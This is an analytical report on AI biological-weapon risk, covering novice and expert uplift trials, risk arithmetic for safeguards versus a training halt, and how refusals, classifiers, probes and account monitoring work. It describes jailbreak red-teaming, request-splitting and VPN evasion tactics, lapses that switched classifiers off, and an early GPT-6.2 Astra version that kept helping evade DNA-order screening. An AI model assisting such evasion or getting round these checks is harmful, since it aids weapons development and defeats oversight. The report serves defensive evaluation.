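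In a trial OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students planned stages of making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with the internet alone. OpenAI had removed some of the model's guardrails. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

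More recent company trials have focused on trained scientists. Anthropic found in 2025 that people with PhD-level training did about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026 it tested 33 PhD-level biologists on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 64% on average, against 37% for those without it, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

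Trials that score written plans show a benefit from AI models more consistently than laboratory studies do. However, a plan can score well and still fail in the laboratory, and the developers choose the tasks, set the marking scheme and publish the results. The trials are also often very small, and Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier studies had only eight to ten participants.

### Why tests and laboratory work disagree

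Language models do very well on written biology tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the leading models could also reliably write protocols for assembling viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. But novices using these models did hardly better at the lab work than novices using a search engine.

One reason is that novices get less out of a model than it can give. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49% by itself, and novices with AI scored 25%. The experts who write the questions in these tests know which details matter, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or may leave out the one detail the model needs to find the fault. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Their confidence in AI also fell over the eight weeks, while the internet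 group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing many times. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts, and reading a protocol doesn't replace that practice. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that they needed to see the work done. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

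SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely on this barrier too much and that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives them some support. Its designers expected cell culture to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it in eight weeks. Other parts of the work proved much harder, so tacit knowledge may be a serious barrier at some steps and a minor one at others.

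Bad advice also explains part of the gap. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' transcripts and notebooks to check how often this happened. It examined a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, a step done at a computer rather than by hand.

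Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to complete the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used a method that could not have worked. Of the remaining 29 people, who had a chance of success, 12 (41%) succeeded.

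This changes how to interpret the trial, though perhaps by less than the 41% suggests. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful and able, so the others might have done worse even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. Still, if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models will remove some of it, but they can't improve a novice's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They think future trials might find more uplift.

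OpenAI seems to accept that written tests have not reflected how messy lab work is. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw data. OpenAI says existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of an ordinary day in the lab. Even a better test of this kind would measure how well the model does the tasks, without showing how much it helps a novice.

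### The models of late 2026

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, covers the model OpenAI released on November 17. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for human experts. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts. The model's scores count only the questions it answered, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary customer would get.

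GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on two others, and SecureBio describes the changes as mixed rather than a distinct step up. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models in May 2026 scored 55% to 61%, so the best scores hardly changed in half a year. Models may have stopped improving quickly at this kind of problem, or the test may have little room left to show improvement.

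SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on longer computer tasks that it carried out by itself. With all its biological safeguards removed, the model reproduced published biological AI tools about as well as their creators, and sometimes slightly better. It scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that DNA companies run on orders, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. SecureBio's most serious concern was about refusals in one early version, which OpenAI then changed.

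*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of two further exercises. In one, the model carried out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including fixing its own mistakes, in a facility with excellent equipment. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for what would count as worrying uplift on this test. In the other, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards, and concluded that the model struggled to produce creative ones. This is reassuring about how much the model helps experts, but it is very weak evidence about novices, who can do harm with known agents and don't need new ideas.

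As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only modest progress after they saw the 2025 result. Their median estimate was that 7% of an AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these estimates before SecureBio and RAND showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures, and they had overestimated how well the AI group would do in the first trial. The present level of novice uplift is unknown, but a fair guess is that it is larger than in mid-2025.

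### What "cannot rule out" means

In 2025 the companies took precautions without a trial showing that novices could make weapons. Righetti explains that for years developers could use written tests to help show that a model was safe, because a model that did worse than an expert could hardly replace one. They lost that argument in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. They had no good replacement, because a laboratory trial takes many months and they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

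When a company says it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the novice tier, it means that the evidence it used to rely on no longer shows that the model is safe. It would say the same about a model that was almost certainly dangerous or one that was probably harmless but hard to test. The tests did stop being reassuring, so it is unfair to dismiss the statement as marketing, as some people do.

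Once a company has committed to ruling out a threshold, it is also very hard to do so. Active Site found no significant uplift, but the upper end of its interval was 2.6, which is too high for a cautious company to rule out a threshold. A trial that could do so would have to be several times larger, and a newer model would be out by the time it was published. A test with no threshold for concern, like OpenAI's simulated laboratory, can neither establish nor rule out a concerning level of uplift.

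### Whether the same evidence would justify a halt

Weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution with small downsides. Suppose, for illustration, that AI help for novices would do 100 units of harm a year if it is real. A safeguard that prevents half the harm, with downsides equivalent to 1 unit, is worth having if the chance that the help is real is above 2%. A halt that prevents all the harm, with downsides equivalent to 50 units, is worth having only if that chance is above 50%. A finding of "cannot rule out" easily supports a probability above 2%, but it can't support one above 50% because it isn't an estimate of the probability.

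This is the main reason to treat the two responses differently, but it depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, the halt would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.5%. Someone worried about a pandemic that kills millions can therefore support a halt on thin evidence without contradiction. They still need to estimate how likely the harm is and how much of it the halt would prevent, and the phrase "cannot rule out" provides neither estimate. It would apply equally to many things that nobody proposes to stop.

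The example also makes a halt look more effective than it would be, because a halt would prevent only the extra help from new models. SecureBio measured small changes between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the extra help from one release to the next can be slight. The total over several generations could still be large, as it was between 2023 and 2026.

Safeguards such as classifiers also slow down scientists when they block legitimate biology questions, and Righetti expects this problem to grow as models become more useful for research. He still thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good classifiers probably take months to develop, so a company that waited for proof would have to rush them out or delay its release. Using classifiers early also gives a company time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block.

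A halt needs stronger evidence, which AI companies could easily afford to gather. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for companies that spend billions on computers. Righetti says that skilled staff are the main shortage and proposes about two large trials a year, each covering several models. Developers would keep releasing models between trials and tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. He considers this tolerable only if a company can correct a release afterwards and the danger between trials is low. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so the evidence has to come before such a model is released.

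### Experts first?

Some biosecurity researchers think that novice trials measure the wrong thing. They argue that when models get better at biology, people who already know the subject benefit first, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Long before an undergraduate can complete the whole sequence with AI, someone with partial training will be able to, so a company that waits for novices to succeed would notice the risk late. Several past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

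The evidence from written work fits this. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised experts' scores by more than students', and Anthropic found clear gains among PhD-level biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested any of this with experts in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial of novices, AI did not help those with more biology experience noticeably more at cell culture, but none of them had much experience.

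Novices could pose more danger than experts as a group because there are far more of them. If one person in a million would kill on a large scale given the ability, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The average expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as the average novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. In the laboratory sequence that Active Site tested, about 6% of novices finished, so experts could be at most about 17 times as likely to succeed. Over a whole attack, from getting the materials to spreading the agent, a novice's chance of success might be so close to zero that experts pose the greater danger.

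The objection is right about timing, and it is a good reason not to take a null result for novices as a sign that AI poses little biological danger. Novice trials are still useful, because only they can show whether a model has reached the novice tier. The most worrying users in the next few years may fall between novices and experts, for example biology graduates who are very good at using AI but lack one or two skills. Half of Active Site's participants were studying biology, so a repeat with final-year students and current models would come quite close to testing this group.

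Testing experts is harder, because a postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years of experience differ more than two beginners do. One proposed solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare their two results. Righetti thinks such trials are feasible but wants pilots to begin now, since researchers will also have to decide what counts as success on a task nobody has done before.

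## Why the novice tier is treated as a problem of access

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, a stronger finding than being unable to rule out such help. In response, it limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and it released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

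The reasoning behind this response is about who the dangerous users are. Anthropic put it briefly when it relaxed its security standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The danger at the novice tier, Anthropic wrote in the changelog, involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", more probably through a universal jailbreak (one that works across many questions) than through theft. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

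1. Most of the added danger comes from a large number of people with little skill, each with a small chance of success.
2. AI greatly improves that chance only for people who can use a model without its safeguards, usually for a long time.
3. Most of these people can't get round good safeguards or steal the weights.
4. Limiting access therefore removes most of the added risk, even if a few people get through.

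Safeguards do not have to be perfect for this argument to hold. If 1,000 people each have the same tiny chance of success, stopping 950 of them removes about 95% of the danger. But this is true only if the 50 who get through are no more dangerous than the rest.

### How many people would try

Amodei worries that if killing millions became easy, someone would eventually do it. Some of the researchers who spoke to Transformer are less sure. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. The Transformer article notes that the average American mass shooter is a man acting alone, without special expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he could. Past attacks can't answer this, because people like him have never had a practical way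 to make a pathogen.

Records of misuse don't settle it either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, five of them biological. Those five involved working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain that they meant any harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Google reported a case closer to the one Amodei fears, in which someone asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised agents (Capital FM, *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, 2026). But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so it would probably have left out a novice whom a classifier stopped at the first question.

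If this premise is wrong because very few novices would ever try to make a weapon, novice uplift is a smaller danger than people fear, which weakens the case for both safeguards and a halt. If it is wrong because many of the dangerous people have some skill, the case for safeguards weakens more than the case for a halt, because skilled people are better at getting what they want from a restricted model.

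### Weeks of help or one good answer

After consulting biosecurity specialists in 2025, Anthropic concluded that models could contribute to an attack mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated questions. These processes take a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimated that a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

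Anthropic therefore designed its protections to deny people prolonged help, since a novice who gets only one forbidden answer is still stuck. It does not try to hide every fact, and it said when it introduced the protections that they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

Anthropic admits that it might be wrong about this, because someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without the model. It says it cannot take a confident view, but it expects that people with months to spend would gain far more from continued help than from a single session.

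Brief help from AI may be enough for novices at some steps, even if a whole project needs much more. In the Active Site trial, many of the novices with AI failed one task after using the wrong materials. A single correct answer at the start might have saved some of them weeks of wasted work.

Classifiers would still have some value in that case, because Anthropic also tries to block short dangerous exchanges and many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. But Anthropic says it would be less confident in its safeguards.

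A novice might also learn enough from questions that look harmless. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it designed its classifiers with the tactic in mind. But few of the novices Zhang and colleagues studied reported any trouble with safeguards. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would deal with the problem by giving the general public high-level explanations of sensitive biology but withholding step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work. That is a sensible limit for novices, who are the least able to fill in the missing steps.

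### One person who shares a way round

Most novices working alone probably can't defeat a good classifier. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The share of people who get through could be higher than 4.4%, though, because one person can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 16 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may unlock only one answer.

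Novices also don't have to find a jailbreak themselves. A jailbreak is a piece of text or a method of writing one, so a skilled person can post it online for others to use. Anthropic considers this the most likely way for a novice to get prolonged help. It says effective universal jailbreaks are already widely known for most models that lack strong classifiers. It had expected such jailbreaks for its own protected models to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. In February 2026 it said it knew of none in the previous six months or more.

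The claim that novices need months of help implies that a jailbreak the company closes within days is of little use to them. If one session is enough, however, a well-prepared novice needs the jailbreak to work for only a day.

Someone could also sell a jailbreak privately. The seller would have to find buyers who would not report it to Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The attacker would have to be one of those buyers and risk being detected. Anthropic thinks this combination is unlikely.

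The share of novices who get unguarded help from AI may be very low for years and then rise close to 100% if someone publishes a good jailbreak that the company can't close. Similarly, few employees could steal a model's weights, but a single thief who published them could give everyone an unguarded copy, so the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the danger.

### Joining a group, or getting a job

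A novice who joins a skilled group does not need to defeat the safeguards personally, because one member can handle the model while others do the laboratory work. Even an unskilled group has an advantage. If each of five members has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Skilled groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have existed, but they are rare, and a larger group has more people who might talk to the police.

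Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover small teams as well as individuals, but safeguards that stop 95% of individuals will stop a smaller share of teams.

The worst known failure required no jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the chats of outside workers paid to talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and the firms that hired them did the vetting. Many of those firms could not have screened out even a novice-tier attacker, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got such a job.

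In February, Anthropic published a list of ways an attacker might get help, including bought jailbreaks, stolen weights and misuse of the exemptions it gives trusted customers. It had not considered the contractors' platforms. It has since raised its assessment of what the risk was in February from "very low" to "low".

The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the workers had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But after this discovery, it thinks other similar gaps are more likely to exist. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key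 to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology.

This was also an accidental test of how many people would misuse an unguarded model. The result was encouraging, but it can't show that such people are too rare to worry about. Even if the review would have caught every case, finding none among 50,000 people is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 17,000. Among 300 million Americans, that would be 18,000 people. The contractors were also at work, and most probably didn't know the filters were off.

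### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how much safeguards and a halt might each achieve:

Added successes a year = attempts × share reaching unguarded help × rise in success chance

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year try to make and use a known agent. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a 0.5% chance with help from a current model without safeguards.

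With no safeguards, everyone gets the help, and AI adds 100 × 1 × 0.004 = 0.4 successes a year, or one every two and a half years. With safeguards that let 5% of people through, it adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Both figures are in addition to the 0.1 successes a year that would happen without AI.

If developers keep training and their next models raise a novice's chance of success with AI help to 2%, the rise from AI help is 1.9 percentage points. The table gives the successes that AI adds each year in all four cases.

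| | Training halts; helped chance stays at 0.5% | Training continues; helped chance rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Safeguards that let 5% through | 0.02 | 0.095 |

If developers already have these safeguards, a halt prevents another 0.075 successful attacks a year (0.095 − 0.02), or about one every 13 years. If each attack killed a million people, the halt would prevent 75,000 expected deaths a year. Whether a halt's benefits outweigh its drawbacks therefore depends on how bad a successful attack would be, as well as how rare it is.

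If developers could have only one of the two, safeguards would do better in this example. Continuing training with safeguards adds 0.095 successes a year, while a halt without them adds 0.4. A halt alone would do better only if more than about 21% of people got through the safeguards, because 100 × 0.21 × 0.019 is about 0.4. That threshold is the rise in success chance from current models divided by the rise from future ones, so it doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

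Whether safeguards do better than a halt depends heavily on how much current models help, however. If they raise the chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.14%, a 1.4-fold increase similar to Active Site's estimate for a single task, a halt without safeguards would leave only 0.04 added successes a year, fewer than the 0.095 from continuing with safeguards. The break-even share would fall from 21% to about 2%. The case for safeguards over a halt is therefore strongest if current models already help novices a lot, and a halt does better if they barely help but their successors will. Rapid progress also favors a halt. If current models raise the chance to 0.5%, as before, but future ones raise it above about 8%, safeguards that let 5% through are worse than a halt alone.

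The example also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical, which they may not be. Suppose AI raises the chances of success by four percentage points for each of the five most capable people and by about 0.2 points for each of the other 95. Without safeguards, AI still adds about 0.4 successes a year. If the safeguards stop the other 95 people but not the five most capable, they prevent only about half of the added successes.

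A shared jailbreak would also change the result. If there is a one in ten chance in any year that a jailbreak spreads to everyone and stays open, the average share getting through rises from 5% to 14.5%. Continuing to train with safeguards then adds about 0.28 successes a year, while a halt with the same safeguards adds about 0.06. The halt therefore prevents about 0.22 successes a year, nearly three times as many as before. Safeguards alone still prevent more successes than a halt alone, but a halt adds more to safeguards when they are less reliable.

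### Why experts are different

The expert tier covers far fewer people, who are much harder to stop. In February, Anthropic said its main concern in this tier was moderately well-resourced programmes developing new weapons, and cited evidence that some governments run such programmes in secret. It considered each step towards an attack plausible but the whole sequence very unlikely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three such programmes are active each year, that 80% of them can get unguarded help, and that the help raises their chance of success from 1% to 5%. The help then adds an expected 0.096 successes a year with safeguards and 0.12 without, so the safeguards prevent only a fifth of the added risk.

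Experts are more likely to get past safeguards, partly because they need less from the model. They can use a general explanation and fill in the details themselves, so OpenAI's practice of withholding those details protects mainly against novices. Experts' questions also look like ordinary biology. Blocking everything that might help them would obstruct legitimate research, and Anthropic said in February that it wasn't clear whether the risk could be made very low without unacceptable drawbacks.

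State-backed users have money, staff and a respectable reason to ask for help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for a project to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The research may have had a peaceful purpose. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, according to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026).

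Skilled teams working on conventional weapons have also got past some safeguards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, hiding its purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. The group's one known test flight seems to have failed. Anthropic's biological classifiers may well be stronger than the protections this group faced, but a patient biological team could use the same tactics.

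Theft is a further problem. When Anthropic introduced its security standard in 2025, it covered criminals, terrorist organisations and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten non-state groups with similar abilities. Anthropic justified this by saying that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This is reasonable for a state laboratory and a model that teaches undergraduate-level skills, but it stops being true once the model can replace a leading weapons specialist.

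An expert's success could also do more harm than a novice's. Doctors may already have a test, vaccine or treatment for a known agent, but some or all of these might fail against a new one. The difference is one of degree, because Anthropic considers robust defences hard to build against known agents too. But a safeguard that usually works is much less reassuring if a single attack could cause far more harm.

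These are good reasons to treat the tiers differently, but the boundary between them is less clear than the companies' thresholds suggest. Until Anthropic reworded its expert threshold in May 2026, a model met it if it could "significantly help" capable teams develop new weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may already give such teams significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts AI replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes.

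Anthropic has responded by restricting access further. Its older safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It now says it can no longer rule out that its newest models would help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Claude Fable 5 blocks a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

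## Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

Someone who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen must get past several safeguards in turn. The first act within moments, while the last may take days. Most published evidence concerns the safeguards that act while the model is answering.

### What happens to a dangerous question

As a first safeguard, developers train the model to refuse explicit requests for weapons. OpenAI also trains its models to give only general answers, which it calls safe completions, to sensitive questions. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has also trained that model to be more cautious, on a wider range of subjects, with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

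Classifiers check the exchange next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one that uses the model's internal calculations and can stop an answer partway. A second system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time. A blocked user gets no answer or only the beginning of one.

A blocked answer also starts a review. At OpenAI, automated systems look at the case first and people review it when necessary. Anthropic outlined a similar arrangement in 2024, in which a small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. The second check can take longer because no user is waiting for it, and it can also detect a pattern across many conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. The company may then suspend the account or, in the worst cases, report the user to the police.

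The last step is to repair the safeguards when staff, paid testers or monitoring systems find a new jailbreak. The company reproduces the jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests them again. If Anthropic could not fix a jailbreak at once, its 2024 plan was to strengthen the standing instructions that the model receives until it had updated the classifiers. OpenAI also runs automated searches for jailbreaks, including after release. For GPT-5.6, these searches used more than 700,000 hours of graphics chip time.

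Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects novices to need repeated help over a long project. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make persistent probing difficult.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of any safeguard layer. In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals was forbidden. A language model then wrote many sample questions and answers for each subject, which the researchers translated and reworded for variety.

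The researchers used the samples to train two classifiers, one to screen the user's question and one to screen the answer as it was generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate rose above a set level. The researchers could cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new samples.

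To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on it. A successful jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

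An improved version was much more practical. It raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, it let through only 4.4% of attempted jailbreaks. As of early 2025, however, human testers had attacked only the earlier version, which had withstood thousands of hours of their attempts but was too impractical for customers.

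The programme also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that their software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after a classifier flagged the answer. Anthropic's later lapse with its contractors' chats was a similar failure, in which the classifiers were never turned on.

Sharma and colleagues estimated how much protection the safeguards would give over a long project, despite their remaining weaknesses. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. In a simple version of this model, where the attacker needs a detailed answer every time, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. For two steps it is 36%. The protection therefore depends heavily on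 how many times a novice needs the model's help. Real steps also differ in difficulty, as the test questions did. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, in which a single classifier judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. In tests, it was harder to defeat than the older pair of classifiers but needed about 50% more computing.

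To reduce computation, the researchers put a much lighter check, called a linear probe, in front of it. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds them up to get one score for how dangerous the exchange looks. Since the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one of Google's open-weight models, the researchers estimated that it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

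A single alarming word can cause a probe to give a false alarm, so the researchers trained it on the average score over 16 tokens. They also weighted the training toward the passages the probe scored as most dangerous, because a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, which Anthropic adapted from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, examines the exchange as well. The system then combines the two:

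Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier did better together than either did alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every 100,000 queries, the probe passed about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal.

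The next table compares the final system with its predecessors. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Finds per million queries | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
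|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system adds about 1% to the computing a model needs, down from about a quarter for the previous generation. A large developer can hardly argue now that good classifiers are too expensive to run.

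Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is smaller when measured against the version of the previous generation that they tested themselves, which had a rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

It is also less certain that the final system is harder to break. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. If it had been no better than the previous generation, the same number of queries would have produced an average of 3.7 such jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so the result is compatible with the final system being no stronger than the two before it. The researchers also changed the payments and the questions partway through the series, so the comparison is rough.

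No one in the paid programme found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in that much detail. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Skilled testers still find ways round safeguards of this kind, and every company that builds them expects that to continue.

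OpenAI publishes its own tests of how well a model resists jailbreaks without help from the classifiers. In the tests for GPT-6 Astra, half the fixed attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks. OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model lost some of that progress. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A company has to test each new model, since a more capable model may be easier to trick than the last one.

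### One model with and without its classifiers

SecureBio found another weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI had supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on, and SecureBio tested whether each version, working as an agent, would help someone evade the checks that DNA companies run on orders.

OpenAI had turned off the biological classifiers in one early version, leaving only the model's trained refusals. This version refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models with the classifiers off had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. The substitution lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio points out that the same help might work for a harmful sequence.

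SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers still off. The classifiers blocked every request to the versions with full production safeguards throughout.

Testing only the customer version would have missed the weakness, because that version would have scored perfectly both before and after the repair. To discover that one layer had almost disappeared, SecureBio needed a copy with the other layers removed, which outside testers can get only if the developer agrees.

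The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was not safe enough even though the classifiers caught everything, because classifiers can fail and companies sometimes relax them for vetted users. At Anthropic, a setting mistakenly removed the classifiers from contractors' chats, which left the model's refusals as the main technical protection. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with its early refusals and made a similar mistake, the model would have helped with nearly every request of this type.

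Suppose, with invented figures, that classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100 and the model answers one in ten of those they miss. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets an answer. With a model that refuses only 2.1% of requests, almost one in 100 does, so the model's refusals add almost no protection. Real layers do not fail independently, because a prompt that fools the model may also fool the classifier. A company therefore gains less from adding another layer of the same type than from adding one that makes different mistakes, as Anthropic found its probe and classifier do.

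There is much less public evidence about slower safeguards such as account monitoring. Anthropic's threat reports list cases the company caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Measuring that would take a test similar to the jailbreak programmes, with testers pursuing a harmless stand-in for a weapons project over several weeks while the company tracks how long its reviewers take to notice.

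### How robust is robust enough?

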